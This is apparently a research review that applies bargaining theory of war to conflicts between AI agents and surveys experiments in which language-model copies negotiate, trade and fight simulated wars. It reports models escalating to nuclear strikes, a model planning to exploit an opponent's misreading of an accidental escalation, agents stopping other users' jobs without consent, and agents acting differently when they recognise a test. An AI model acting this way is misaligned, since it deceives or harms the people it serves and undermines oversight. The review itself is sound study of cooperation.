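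As with a draw for an indivisible prize, the loser of the simulation gets nothing and can still start a real fight. Suppose both agents accept that the simulation reproduces the real odds, so that the stronger one wins it 90% of the time. If A loses, it lowers its estimate of its own chance of winning a real fight from 80% to 45%, but fighting is still worth 45 − 20 = 25 to it. If B loses, its estimate falls from 70% to 30%, and fighting is worth 10. Either loser would do better by fighting than by honouring the result.

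The simulation therefore replaces the disagreement with a commitment problem. Of the three decision theories, only updateless decision theory can lead the loser to honour the result. Before agreeing to the contest, each agent needs good evidence that the other has a policy of honouring the result. Otherwise it would be agreeing to give up everything if it lost and to fight anyway if it won.

A and B could avoid this problem by treating the simulation as evidence instead of a lottery. If A wins once, both agents revise their estimates, and any split that gives A between about 69 and 90 units is better for both than fighting. If B wins once, A's range is 25 to about 33 units. Either result brings their beliefs close enough together for a deal. Because the loser gets at least what it now expects from a fight, it has no reason to break the deal unless it could gain from a surprise attack or a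 later shift in power.

This works only if both agents trust the simulation. Agents that disagree about how a war would go may well disagree about what a realistic simulation should include. A might think B's defences would fail under pressure, while B builds the simulation assuming they hold. Each would then see a simulated defeat as proof that the simulation was badly designed. An accurate simulation would also have to include each side's real plans and weaknesses, so the agents would need the protections for disclosure described earlier.

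### When the two sides analyse evidence differently

Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about the chance of victory, because they may analyse the same data in very different ways and because both sides would have little evidence. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, weapons that work against people may be useless against software, and a score on an AI benchmark doesn't translate into a chance of winning.

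Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident. Some may refuse to believe that AI could be a real opponent, and so treat their own victory as certain. With the costs in the running example, they would need 80 of the 100 units to agree to peace. The AI could accept the remaining 20 only if it put its own chance of winning at 40% or less.

As a remedy, Goldstein proposes designing AI systems to analyse information in ways similar to humans. This would help by bringing the two sides' estimates closer together, even if it didn't make them more accurate. Two sides that make the same mistake about who would win can still find a division that both accept. But copying human judgment could also copy human overconfidence, which would push the estimates apart because each side tends to overrate its own chances. The two sides need to judge a contest between any two parties in the same way, with neither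 favouring itself.

### What each standard does about priors

A standard that covers only the decision rule does not remove this cause of conflict, because all three decision theories take an agent's probabilities as given. An updateless agent may be particularly stubborn, because it judges its policies by the prior it had before seeing the evidence. If holding out for a large share looked like a good policy under that prior, the agent may still follow it after evidence shows that the agent is weak.

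A standard with a bargaining rule doesn't help much either. If the rule divides the capacity according to each agent's chance of winning, A will claim 80 units and B will claim 70. An even split avoids this dispute, but A still expects more from fighting than from that split. No rule for dividing 100 units can satisfy both agents when they need 110 between them.

Once the agents have disclosed what they know, a full standard removes the disagreement and a bargaining range reappears. But two agents with the same prior and evidence could still reach different estimates if one had less time or computing power to work out the implications. Fearon could set such cases aside as bounded rationality, but someone assessing real systems has to account for them. The standard might therefore require both agents to use the estimate from a shared forecasting program, run on all the disclosed evidence,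 whenever a dispute could become destructive.

Each agent also needs to know that the other will act on the shared estimate. A neural network doesn't store its prior separately, where an opponent could read it. An agent might report the standard estimate of 50% while planning around 80%, and hide the discrepancy in any test dispute that it recognises.

### Would common training give a common prior?

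Developers might hope to give agents a common prior without writing one down, by building them from the same base model or training them on the same data. Such agents would probably agree about many things. Copies of one model will give identical estimates if they receive identical inputs and use no randomness.

Agents trained on the same data don't necessarily share prior beliefs. Clifton noted that agents can estimate different models from the same dataset if they use different methods. Later training can also change the beliefs of two agents that began as copies, for instance if one developer rewards confidence and the other rewards caution. And after each agent has worked for its own company for a year, they will remember different experiences. These are differences in information rather than priors, so disclosure could remove them in principle, but it may be impossible to list everything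 an agent has learned.

Even identical agents may disagree once they take sides. If training has made a model optimistic about whatever team it belongs to, two copies on opposing sides will each expect to win. If both put their own chance at 75%, for example, each would need 55 units, even though they had the same training and evidence.

An assessor can test whether two agents share the same prior beliefs by giving both the same evidence about a possible fight and asking each for its own side's chance of winning. Swapping the agents' sides would show whether they favour whichever side they are on. The two estimates don't have to add up to exactly 100%, but any excess over 100% should be well below the combined cost of fighting as a share of the prize. The assessor should also record which offers each agent accepts, to check that the agents act on the estimates they report. An agent that reports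 a 50% chance of winning but keeps refusing half the prize may be acting on a different prior, or it may value half the prize at less than half the value of the whole.

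## Checking for differences in values and ideas of fairness

Suppose A and B have shown each other everything relevant, agree on the odds, can divide the capacity and would keep a deal. A works for a hospital and B for a shipping company, and each would like all 100 units. Their different values give them something to dispute but no reason to fight. Fearon already assumed that the two sides want opposite things, since every unit A gains is a unit B loses. The range from 30 to 70 still exists because both would rather avoid the damage from fighting.

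Different values can even make a deal easier. Suppose 50 of the units are fast processors and 50 are storage. A values each processor at 1.5 and each storage unit at 0.5, while B values them the other way round. An even split of both is worth 50 to each agent, but if A takes all the processors and B takes all the storage, each gets 75. If the agents had identical values, no trade away from the even split would benefit both.

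The dangerous values are those that make an agent more willing to fight, which Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences. An agent can have them and still follow its decision procedure perfectly.

### Spite

Suppose each agent's score is its own holdings minus a fraction s of the other's. An agent ignores what the other has when s = 0, and when s = 1, each unit the other holds lowers its score as much as a unit of its own raises it.

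1. A split that gives A x units is worth x − s(100 − x) to A.
2. A fight leaves each agent with an expected 30 units, so it is worth 30 − 30s to A.
3. A prefers the split when x is greater than (30 + 70s)/(1 + s). B needs more than the same amount for itself.

| s | Splits both prefer to fighting (A's share) | Cost of fighting that would give the same range without spite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 to 70 | 20 each |
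| 1/7 | 35 to 65 | 15 each |
| 1/2 | About 43 to 57 | 6.7 each |
| 1 | Only 50, which is no better than fighting | 0 |

Spite makes fighting less bad for an agent because the other agent's losses partly make up for its own. Whatever the odds, two equally spiteful agents bargain as two agents without spite would if a fight took 20(1 − s)/(1 + s) units from each of them.

Even mild spite can therefore bring back problems that the agents would otherwise avoid. In the earlier example of private strength, no settlement could always keep the peace unless a fight cost each agent at least 15 units. The effective cost falls below this once s is above one seventh. Above the same level of spite, a 65% chance of winning for whoever attacks first is enough to make each agent attack a peaceful opponent. At s = 1/2, a deal is possible only if the agents' estimates of their own chances overlap by no more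 than about 13 percentage points, compared with 40 points without spite.

The choice of decision theory still matters when s is below 1. In the 65% case with s = 1/2, two evidential agents keep the peace if each thinks the other's choice is more than 82% likely to match its own. When s is above 1, two agents that expect to choose alike both choose to fight. At s = 1.2, for example, an even split is worth 50 − 60 = −10 to each agent, and a fight is worth 30 − 36 = −6. Both agents would prefer that all the capacity be destroyed, which is worth 0 to each.

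Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite broadly, including a desire to harm only agents that seem to have done wrong, or only members of some group. Such an agent might show no spite in tests against peaceful opponents but a great deal after an offer it considers insulting.

### Risk-seeking and unforgiving agents

The bargaining range can also disappear when agents like risk. In the earlier example, where each agent values a share at its square, each needs about 55 of the 100 units, so no split satisfies both. If the agents like risk less and value a share at the share raised to the power 1.5, each needs about 45 units, which leaves some room for a deal. The range disappears at a power of about 1.74.

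Fearon compared a leader who likes this kind of risk to a compulsive gambler, and suggested Hitler as a possible example. But even such agents would rather draw lots at even odds than fight, provided the loser will honour the result. A standard that lets agents draw lots over indivisible stakes should therefore let them do so over divisible stakes too.

An unforgiving agent would rather keep punishing the other side than accept a settlement it dislikes. Suppose each agent thinks it deserves at least 60 units, and accepting less feels like losing a further u units. An even split is then worth 50 − u to each agent, and both prefer to fight if u is above 20. They behave like agents that have committed to incompatible demands, but a better way of choosing commitments wouldn't help them because, as Clifton points out, they never chose theirs.

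Two exact copies of such an agent would also fight, even though they share a procedure, a prior and values. Their values are the same only in the sense that each wants more for itself. If both wanted the hospital to have the capacity, and both knew this, they would have nothing to dispute.

### How training could produce these values

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might make an agent spiteful:

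- Other agents may concede more to an agent they believe is spiteful. If B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it has to give A about 43 units when A's s is one half, but only 30 when A has no spite.
- Harming opponents may directly improve an agent's score, for example if developers keep only the agent that finishes first.
- An agent may learn from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
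- An agent may learn a useful habit, such as punishing cheats, and apply it too widely.

Training may also fail to correct excessive punishment. If agents learn to cooperate because each threatens permanent punishment for cheating, nobody cheats, so nobody carries out the threat. The developers then never see how harsh the punishment would be, and nothing in training makes it milder.

Competitions can reward both spite and risk-taking. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which a player can secretly lower its opponent's score by 100 points. A player that wants a high score has no reason to do this, but one that wants a high rank would even give up a few points to do it. If only the top few places earn a prize, a player may also prefer a small chance of coming first to a reliably good score.

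Oesterheld's solution is to divide the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only against its own, so it gains nothing by harming an opponent. With 40 entrants, though, each meets only about half as many opponents, so the results are weaker evidence of how good its strategy is.

Macé and colleagues also suggest rewarding agents for absolute performance, removing games in which one side can gain only at the other's expense, and searching for situations that provoke spite. Removing spite is difficult partly because developers want agents to punish some uncooperative behaviour, and it can be hard to tell justified punishment from spite. An agent known to be free of spite may also receive worse offers, like the 30 units instead of 43. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals often won't know an agent's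 preferences. If a standard required both developers to remove spite, neither would be at a disadvantage, provided each could verify that the other had complied.

### Measuring the values of existing models

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested eight language models for something like spite. Each model chose how many points it and another model would receive, and could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead and what the other had supposedly chosen. One version offered these options:

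| Points for itself | Points for the other | Values of s for which an agent would choose this |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Below 1/6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/6 to 2/3 |
| 2 | −2 | 2/3 to 3/4 |
| −1 | −6 | Above 3/4 |

The last column applies the spite formula used above. Llama-4-Maverick moved from moderate choices to ones that heavily penalised the other model and also lowered its own score, which would fit an s of at least two thirds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing the second option. They described their choices as ethical and good for both sides, although the second option lowered their own score by one point and the other model's by six.

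These models are all more than a year old. The instructions also described the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead, so some may have concluded that their task was to win. The results are therefore weak evidence of lasting spite, but an agent that treats a real dispute as a contest would be dangerous for the same reason.

Models also differ in how altruistically they act without special instructions. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that some, including o3-mini, were self-interested by default but became more altruistic when they saw social norms on a message board. Others, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, pursued the collective good even when it left them worse off. Developers may not have intended such differences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that language models have strong and stable preferences about how to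 spend their time, and that many of these don't seem to come from deliberate training.

Asking an agent about its values doesn't reliably reveal them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gave models 15 standard tests of preferences and had them play three games in which individual and group interests conflict. The test results didn't consistently predict how the models played, but preferences inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others. An assessor should therefore estimate an agent's spite from what it does in disputes, including those in which the other side has provoked it.

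### Different ideas of a fair split

Agents with none of these dangerous values can still fight because they disagree about what is fair. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* describes one way this could happen, which Clifton calls the equilibrium selection problem. When agents deal with each other repeatedly, many divisions can be stable, because each agent can threaten to punish the other for departing from the agreed one. Two developers might each succeed in training a group of agents to treat one another fairly, but the groups could settle on different divisions. When agents from the two groups meet, each may treat the other's idea of fairness as cheating.

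Clifton's example is a repeated game of Chicken with unequal payoffs. If the players took turns giving way, the first would earn an average of 1.75 and the second 0.5. To earn equal amounts, they would have to play one outcome twelve times for every seven of the other. The second player might also demand extra because it can hurt the first player more than the first can hurt it. All three positions have some logic, so an assessor can't show that an agent is safe by testing it only with agents trained alongside it.

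An agent may refuse an unfair offer, even when fighting is worse, because a policy of refusing protects it from exploitation. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges notes that agents could acquire such a policy from training or by imitating people, whose standards vary. One study used a game in which one person proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Average offers were usually 42% to 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies.

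*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose developers trained them to follow different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. In its simplest example, two players want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach gives the highest total, while Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player. A coin toss between the two gives the highest product of the players' expected payoffs, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

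The same principles disagree in the running example if each unit is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, and a fight still leaves each agent with an expected 30 units.

| Principle | What it recommends | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The highest total value that leaves neither side worse off than fighting | 70 | 30 |
| Nash | The highest product of the two sides' gains over fighting | 50 | 50 |
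| Egalitarian | The largest possible gain for whichever side gains less | About 43 | About 57 |

If A follows the utilitarian principle and B follows Nash, A claims 70 units and B claims 50, so they fight. If they swap principles, A claims 50, B claims 30, and 20 units are left over. Whether a disagreement about fairness is harmful can therefore depend on which agent holds which view. Developers have a reason to prefer the principle that favours their own agent.

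### Experiments on disagreements about fairness

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then made them play together. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. They did much worse in games where different principles implied different outcomes.

In one such game, two agents move around a grid and collect coins. They can collect some coins only by acting together, which produces the highest total but benefits one agent more. Under a principle that also gives weight to equality, the disadvantaged agent may sometimes take a coin of its own. The next table shows how well pairs of agents did. A score of 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the principles, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

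| First agent's principle | Second agent's principle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Highest total | 0.82 |
| Total and equality | Total and equality | 0.95 |
| Highest total | Total and equality | 0.12 |
| Total and equality | Highest total | 0.92 |
| Highest total | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Total and equality | 0.91 |

The difference between 0.12 and 0.92 may have the same explanation as in the running example, where one pairing claims too much and the other leaves some unclaimed. The agents used a form of tit-for-tat, and each sometimes mistook the other's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

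The agents labelled "either" could switch principles. If one saw that its opponent was following another acceptable principle, it chose again from its own list of acceptable principles. It punished only behaviour that fitted none of them. Making one agent flexible in this way raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

A flexible agent is easy to exploit, though. If its opponent accepts only one principle, the flexible agent ends up following it, so developers gain by making their agents stubborn. But two stubborn agents that insist on different principles fail to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design fully avoids this tradeoff. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) recommends that agents keep their punishments proportionate and settle for partial cooperation when they can't agree on what is fair. This would limit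 the damage when an agent mistakes a different idea of fairness for cheating.

### What a bargaining rule settles

A rule-only standard does not remove this disagreement about fairness, and would not even if it also fixed the prior. A standard with a bargaining rule can settle it by specifying one principle for both agents. The bargaining rule matters most when the agents' positions are unequal, because in a symmetric dispute every impartial principle leads to the same outcome, such as an even split or a fair coin toss.

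The rule should specify actions as well as a principle. Two agents can aim for the highest total and still get in each other's way because they have learned different methods of reaching it. This may be why independently trained agents with the same principle scored 0.82 instead of 1 in the coin game.

A harder problem is that some principles require the agents to compare how much they value things. In the example, the utilitarian split gives A 70 units because a unit is worth 2 to A and 1 to B. If B said that a unit was worth 3 to it, B would get the 70 units instead. Neither agent could check such a claim by watching what the other did, because multiplying all of an agent's values by the same number doesn't change any of its choices. Reading the other's code wouldn't be enough either, because a developer could multiply all the values in the code by the same number without changing the agent's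 behavior.

The egalitarian principle has the same weakness, but the Nash principle does not. If A multiplies all its values by ten, the product of the gains is ten times larger for every split, so 50–50 is still best. Stastny and colleagues note that the Kalai–Smorodinsky principle, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, is also unaffected. But Baumann warns that cooperation can fail because one side considers the Nash solution fair and the other prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky, even if both know all the payoffs.

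The Nash principle also depends on what each agent expects from a fight, so agents have the same reason to misrepresent their values as they have to misrepresent their costs. Suppose B has no spite and A convinces B that A's s is one half. A then appears to need about 43 units to settle, and its share under the Nash split rises from 50 to about 57. Spite affects choices, so an assessor can test an agent's claim about it, but an agent that recognises the test can act more spiteful than it is.

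The earlier rule of dividing the units in proportion to each agent's chance of winning avoids these problems by ignoring values. For two equally spiteful agents, this split is inside the bargaining range whenever s is below 1. But it misses beneficial trades, such as giving A all the processors and B all the storage. The standard could make the proportional split the default and let the agents replace it with any trade that both prefer. Agents that exaggerate their values could then miss a good trade, but they would still have the default split.

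### Merging the agents

A and B could instead build a single successor that maximises a weighted sum of their values. Suppose each agent's utility is the logarithm of its holdings, so extra units matter less as it gets more. If A's values have weight w and B's have weight 1 − w, the successor gives A 100w units. Demanding a weight of 0.7 then means demanding 70 units, so choosing the weights is the same bargain as before.

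Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because their effect depends on the scale of each agent's values. If A doubles all its values before the merger, equal weights give it about 67 units instead of 50. The agents could prevent this by agreeing on a common scale, but each would want a scale that favoured itself.

The weighted sum can also be a poor way to carry out an agreement. If both agents value every unit equally, however many they have, a successor gives all the capacity to A when w is slightly above one half and to B when it is slightly below. At exactly one half, every division of the capacity gives the same sum. The agents would have to write the agreed shares into the successor's goals as well.

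Merging helps when spite is mild. If both agents have the same level of spite s and equal weights, the successor's score is (1 − s) times their total holdings. When s is below 1, the successor wants to maximize that total, so it has no reason to waste any of it on a fight. When s is above 1, it wants to minimize the total.

### Compatible separate systems or one joint system

Torges compares two ways for developers to prevent conflict between their AI systems. They can build separate systems with compatible ways of bargaining, which is close to a standard with a bargaining rule, or build one joint system. Either way, the developers have to divide the benefits. With separate systems, they argue over which bargaining rule to adopt, and with a joint system, they argue over its goals or their shares of ownership.

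Torges doubts that it is safe to leave this argument to more capable AI systems. Any principle the systems choose will favour one of them, so they need to bargain over the principle. If they disagree about how to do that, they have another bargaining problem, and so on. Sufficiently reasonable systems might reach an agreement through discussion, but training isn't guaranteed to produce such systems, and it may already have given the AI systems fixed views about fairness.

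Developers may find it easier to agree on a bargaining rule because they know less about who will benefit from it. If A's developer can't tell whether its agent will usually be the stronger or weaker side, it has little reason to hold out for a rule that favours strength, but it does know that a destructive conflict would be bad. Torges also expects loss aversion to make people care more about avoiding catastrophe than about getting slightly better terms. This suggests agreeing on the rule early, while both sides are still uncertain.

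Torges prefers a joint system as a way to prevent conflict. It eliminates bargaining between the AI systems and would be harder for a developer to abandon. The developers would also have less reason to race each other. But a single system has to serve people who may still disagree about what it should do, and merging two organisations is expensive and hard to manage.

Torges expects many developers to choose compatible systems, and knows of no case in which organisations merged or built a single system specifically to solve a coordination problem. Organisations usually adopt technical standards instead. Agreements on standards can be largely self-enforcing, because a developer whose agent uses a different bargaining rule risks a conflict that hurts both sides. This holds only if neither agent could gain by attacking by surprise or by breaking the deal after growing stronger.

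## Testing the analysis on language models that face copies of themselves

When one language model acts for both sides of a dispute, the two agents come about as close to sharing a decision procedure as existing systems can. They have the same training and give the same range of responses to the same text. Researchers can still give the copies different information, roles and goals, and see whether they fight. Few of these experiments were designed to test Fearon's explanations, and in most of them conflict could have several causes at once.

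### Simulated nations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that is now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2023. In each run, one model played all eight nations in a simulated world for 14 turns. Each nation could send private messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one neutral, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack, and ran each combination 10 times.

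All five models escalated early, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. The nations they controlled also kept building up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time.

In one run, GPT-3.5 was playing a nation called Red when its rival Purple acquired nuclear weapons. Red launched a full nuclear attack to remove the threat, which looks like preventive war. But Red also wrote that it wanted to establish its dominance in the region, and Rivera and colleagues had given some nations the goal of changing the world order and others the goal of preserving it. The nations also had no way to make binding agreements. Copies of a model can fight, but this experiment can't separate the effects of conflicting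 goals from those of commitment problems.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises, in three of which a model played against itself.

| Model on both sides | Crisis | First nuclear-level move | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A rising power challenges a declining one | Turn 4 | The rising side won on turn 7 after threatening the other's cities |
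| GPT-5.2 | A test of each side's credibility with its allies | Turn 6 | Stalemate after 40 turns, with nothing beyond nuclear signalling |
| Gemini 3 Flash | A contest with a deadline | Turn 1 | One side won after 9 turns |

The Claude game doesn't fit the theory of preventive war very well. In Fearon's model the declining side attacks early, but here the rising side made the decisive threat. It was close to defeat at the time and argued that it couldn't win with conventional forces.

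The Gemini game contains a clearer example of private information. Payne's simulation sometimes made a nuclear-level action more severe than the player had intended, and only that player could see that this was an accident. After one such accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now probably thought Gemini was more reckless than it was, and planned to exploit this. No model in the 21 games told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident.

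Each model played only one game against a copy of itself, and each game used a different crisis, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 stayed calm because of its training or its scenario. Payne also gave the copies different characters, describing one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable and willing to take risks. The rules awarded territory to whichever side escalated further and included no procedure for agreeing to divide it.

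### When each copy can strike first

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The agents rank the outcomes as in the earlier first-strike example.

Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini on four versions of a game, with 20 games per model in each version. The same model apparently played every role in each game. The agents had no private strength or costs to hide and nothing to divide, so the temptation to attack first is the most likely cause of war.

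| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars in which only one agent attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents who don't know how long the game will last | 65% | 48% |
| Three agents | 81% | 22% |
| Two agents who know there are exactly 10 periods | 100% | 35% |
| Two agents who can send non-binding messages | 43% | 79% |

The third version fits the theory of commitment problems best. Every game had a limit of 10 periods, and this version changed only whether the agents knew it. When the end is unknown, a causal agent may hold back because attacking would also end a long run of peaceful payoffs. When the end is known, it should attack in the last period, so it should also attack in the period before, and so on back to the first. Gemini and GPT-5 wrote out this argument. Sonnet went to war in all 20 games of this version, though it had kept the peace in all 20 games of the first.

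The first version also shows how closely the choices of two copies match, which matters for evidential decision theory. In the 60 games without Sonnet, both agents attacked in 27, only one attacked in 25, and neither attacked in 8. The copies thus made the same choice 58% of the time. If they had chosen independently with the same average attack rate, they would have matched about 55% of the time.

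In the earlier first-strike example, an evidential agent needed a match to be more than 71% likely before it would keep the peace. Chupilkin gave the agents only a ranking of outcomes, so that threshold doesn't apply exactly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that copies will choose alike. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so one copy can produce an argument for caution while the other produces an argument for a first strike.

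Most of the reduction in war in the version with messages must have come from telling the agents that they would be able to talk. They could not read each other's messages until after the first period, and 33 of the 34 wars in that version began in the first period.

### Bargaining with more or less information

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) come closest to varying a single cause. They had copies of each of ten models bargain, trade and bid against each other, and changed only what each agent's instructions revealed about the others.

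In the bargaining game, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value take turns proposing a price. Erdogan and colleagues used 15 pairs of costs and values, all of which allowed a profitable deal, and let each side start once per pair. They compared agents who knew only that a profitable deal existed with agents who knew the exact figures. The first condition resembles a dispute in which both sides know that fighting is wasteful but not what the other would accept.

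| Model on both sides | What the agents knew | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Evenness of the deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | A deal exists | 70% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Exact figures | 93% | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | A deal exists | 80% | 0.89 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Exact figures | 100% | 0.17 |

Evenness is 1 when the two sides share the gain equally and 0 when one side takes all of it.

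As the theory predicts, removing private information prevented most of the missed deals. It also made some splits less even. When a GPT-5.1 seller could make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, it got 69% of the gain if it knew only that a deal existed and 97% if it knew the buyer's value. Similarly, A demands 70 units in the running example when it knows B's cost. But copies of Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gain almost equally when they had six messages and exact figures.

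Full disclosure lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. The gain fell from 95% of the maximum to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7. The prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but buyers offered less and sellers asked for more, so many of the pairs failed to trade. Disclosure removed the private information but gave the agents no rule for dividing the gains they now knew were available, so they failed in the same way as A and B do when each demands 60 of the 100 units.

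There is less evidence that copies mislead each other. In one trade between two copies of GPT-5.1, an agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised that agent's share of the gain from 27% to 93%. The other copy, which had full information, objected and got a more even deal. The paper's clearest example of a false statement about a private cost comes from a game between two different models.

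Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a third copy, which proposed a trade that the other two could accept or reject. With exact values, this mediator came close to the largest possible total gain. When the negotiating agents had the exact values instead, all four models tested did worse than when they knew only each other's order of preference. These results are encouraging for proposals to let copies inspect secrets in a sealed environment and report only a settlement. But the mediator was told to maximise the total gain, so the experiment changed an agent's goal as well as who had the information.

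### Separate agents or one agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) also reports an experiment that roughly corresponds to Torges's choice between compatible separate systems and one joint system. It compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. The experiment used five models and 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement per scenario.

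In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not talk | 7% | 2% |

Much of the loss came from agents doing nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Private information and disagreement over shares could also have contributed, because each agent at first knew only its own user's jobs and the team had no agreed way to rank the jobs.

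Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents running Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Taking capacity from another user can therefore raise the total score when nobody else is setting priorities, even though that user is worse off.

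A second setting comes close to testing a standard that includes a bargaining rule. Four users each wanted a software fix included before a deadline, and there wasn't time for all four fixes. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, against 92% for a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams reached about 97%. Sonnet 5 teams did about as well when also told to drop the last fix. The agents kept their separate users and goals, so a shared rule about who goes first was enough to close the gap. This test covered only three scenarios, with far fewer runs than the main comparison.

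A task of booking medical appointments tested how teams handle scattered information. When patients gave the facts about their urgency over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 93% for a single agent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, teams succeeded 93% of the time and a single agent 97%. Opus 5 teams trailed a single agent by about the same amount in both cases, and usually some agent had all the facts about a patient but still failed to book the appointment. The scattered facts were not private information in Fearon's sense, because nobody gained by hiding them.

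Sharing a procedure can even cause coordination to fail. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of nine agents chose which service to send a request to, and at most eight requests could succeed. With all five models tested, the agents left some capacity unused after seeing the same record of past successes. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss. In Sol and Gemini, giving all nine the same number led to a markedly different result, although the agents chose each service almost equally often overall. Agents that reason alike from the same evidence may all make the same claim when they need to make different ones, as A and B do when both claim a cluster that only one can use.

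### Why a model is an imperfect stand-in for a rational agent

Language models don't reliably maximise expected utility. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making prices in 13 of the 180 bargaining games in which it lacked exact figures. In one, as a buyer that valued the item at 41.4, it agreed to pay 55. In 11 of the 13, the model recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. A fight in a test may therefore be just a slip of this kind.

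Instructions can change how a model decides as well as what information it has. Erdogan and colleagues told trading agents that their sole objective was their own gain and that equal gains were not a goal, so these instructions caused some of the hard bargaining. In the medical setting, Paliskara and colleagues raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% by telling every agent to book a visit the same day and to follow through. An assessor who tests a standard with one set of instructions learns little about how the same model would behave with another.

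The stakes are also fictional. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real consequences, but no copy actually lost hardware or territory. A model may treat such a game as an exercise in strategy, or as a story that needs a dramatic ending, and behave differently when it controls real systems. Its written reasons don't prove how it viewed the game. Chupilkin notes that such reasons are text generated under the experiment's instructions and don't give direct access to a stable state of mind.

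### A test that isolates each cause

None of these experiments compares binding with non-binding deals with everything else fixed, and none covers the whole list of causes. A test based on the running example could do both. The tester would start with two copies, both given the odds and the costs of fighting. One copy would make an offer, the other would accept it or fight, and the software would enforce any deal. The theory predicts no fights in this setup, so any that occur would measure the model's errors. The tester would then add one cause at a time, followed by its remedy.

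| Cause | Change to the game | Predicted fights | Remedy to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private costs | Only the agent receiving the offer knows its cost, between 0 and 40 | 25% | Reveal the cost |
| Private strength | Only the agent receiving the offer knows whether its chance of winning is 80% or 20% | 50% | Let it prove its strength |
| First strike | Deals don't bind, and a surprise attack wins 75% of the time | 100% | Make deals binding |
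| Power shift | The dispute repeats, and one side's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 80% | 100% | Make promises about later periods binding |
| Indivisible stakes | One side must get all 100 units | 100% | Offer an even draw that binds both |
| Different priors | One agent puts its own chance at 80%, the other at 70%, and each knows the other's estimate | 100% | Give both the same forecast |
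| Spite | Each agent's score falls by 1.2 for every unit the other holds | 100% | Remove the penalty |
| Fairness | The agents follow principles that award them 70 and 50 units | 100% | Give both the same principle |

The predictions assume causal agents that care only about their expected score, except where the change gives them another goal. The tester should also try each remedy on causes it isn't meant to address. For example, revealing costs should make no difference to copies that are tempted to strike first. Quek's experiments with people suggest the same.

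Parts of the software already exist. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a game generator for *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*. Its games have binding commitments, goals that can be divisible or all-or-nothing, and player values that can be open or hidden. They have tried it with planning and learning algorithms, but it could also supply disputes for language models. The game in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) combines a written message with a formal price in every round, so a tester could compare what an agent says about its costs with the offers it accepts.

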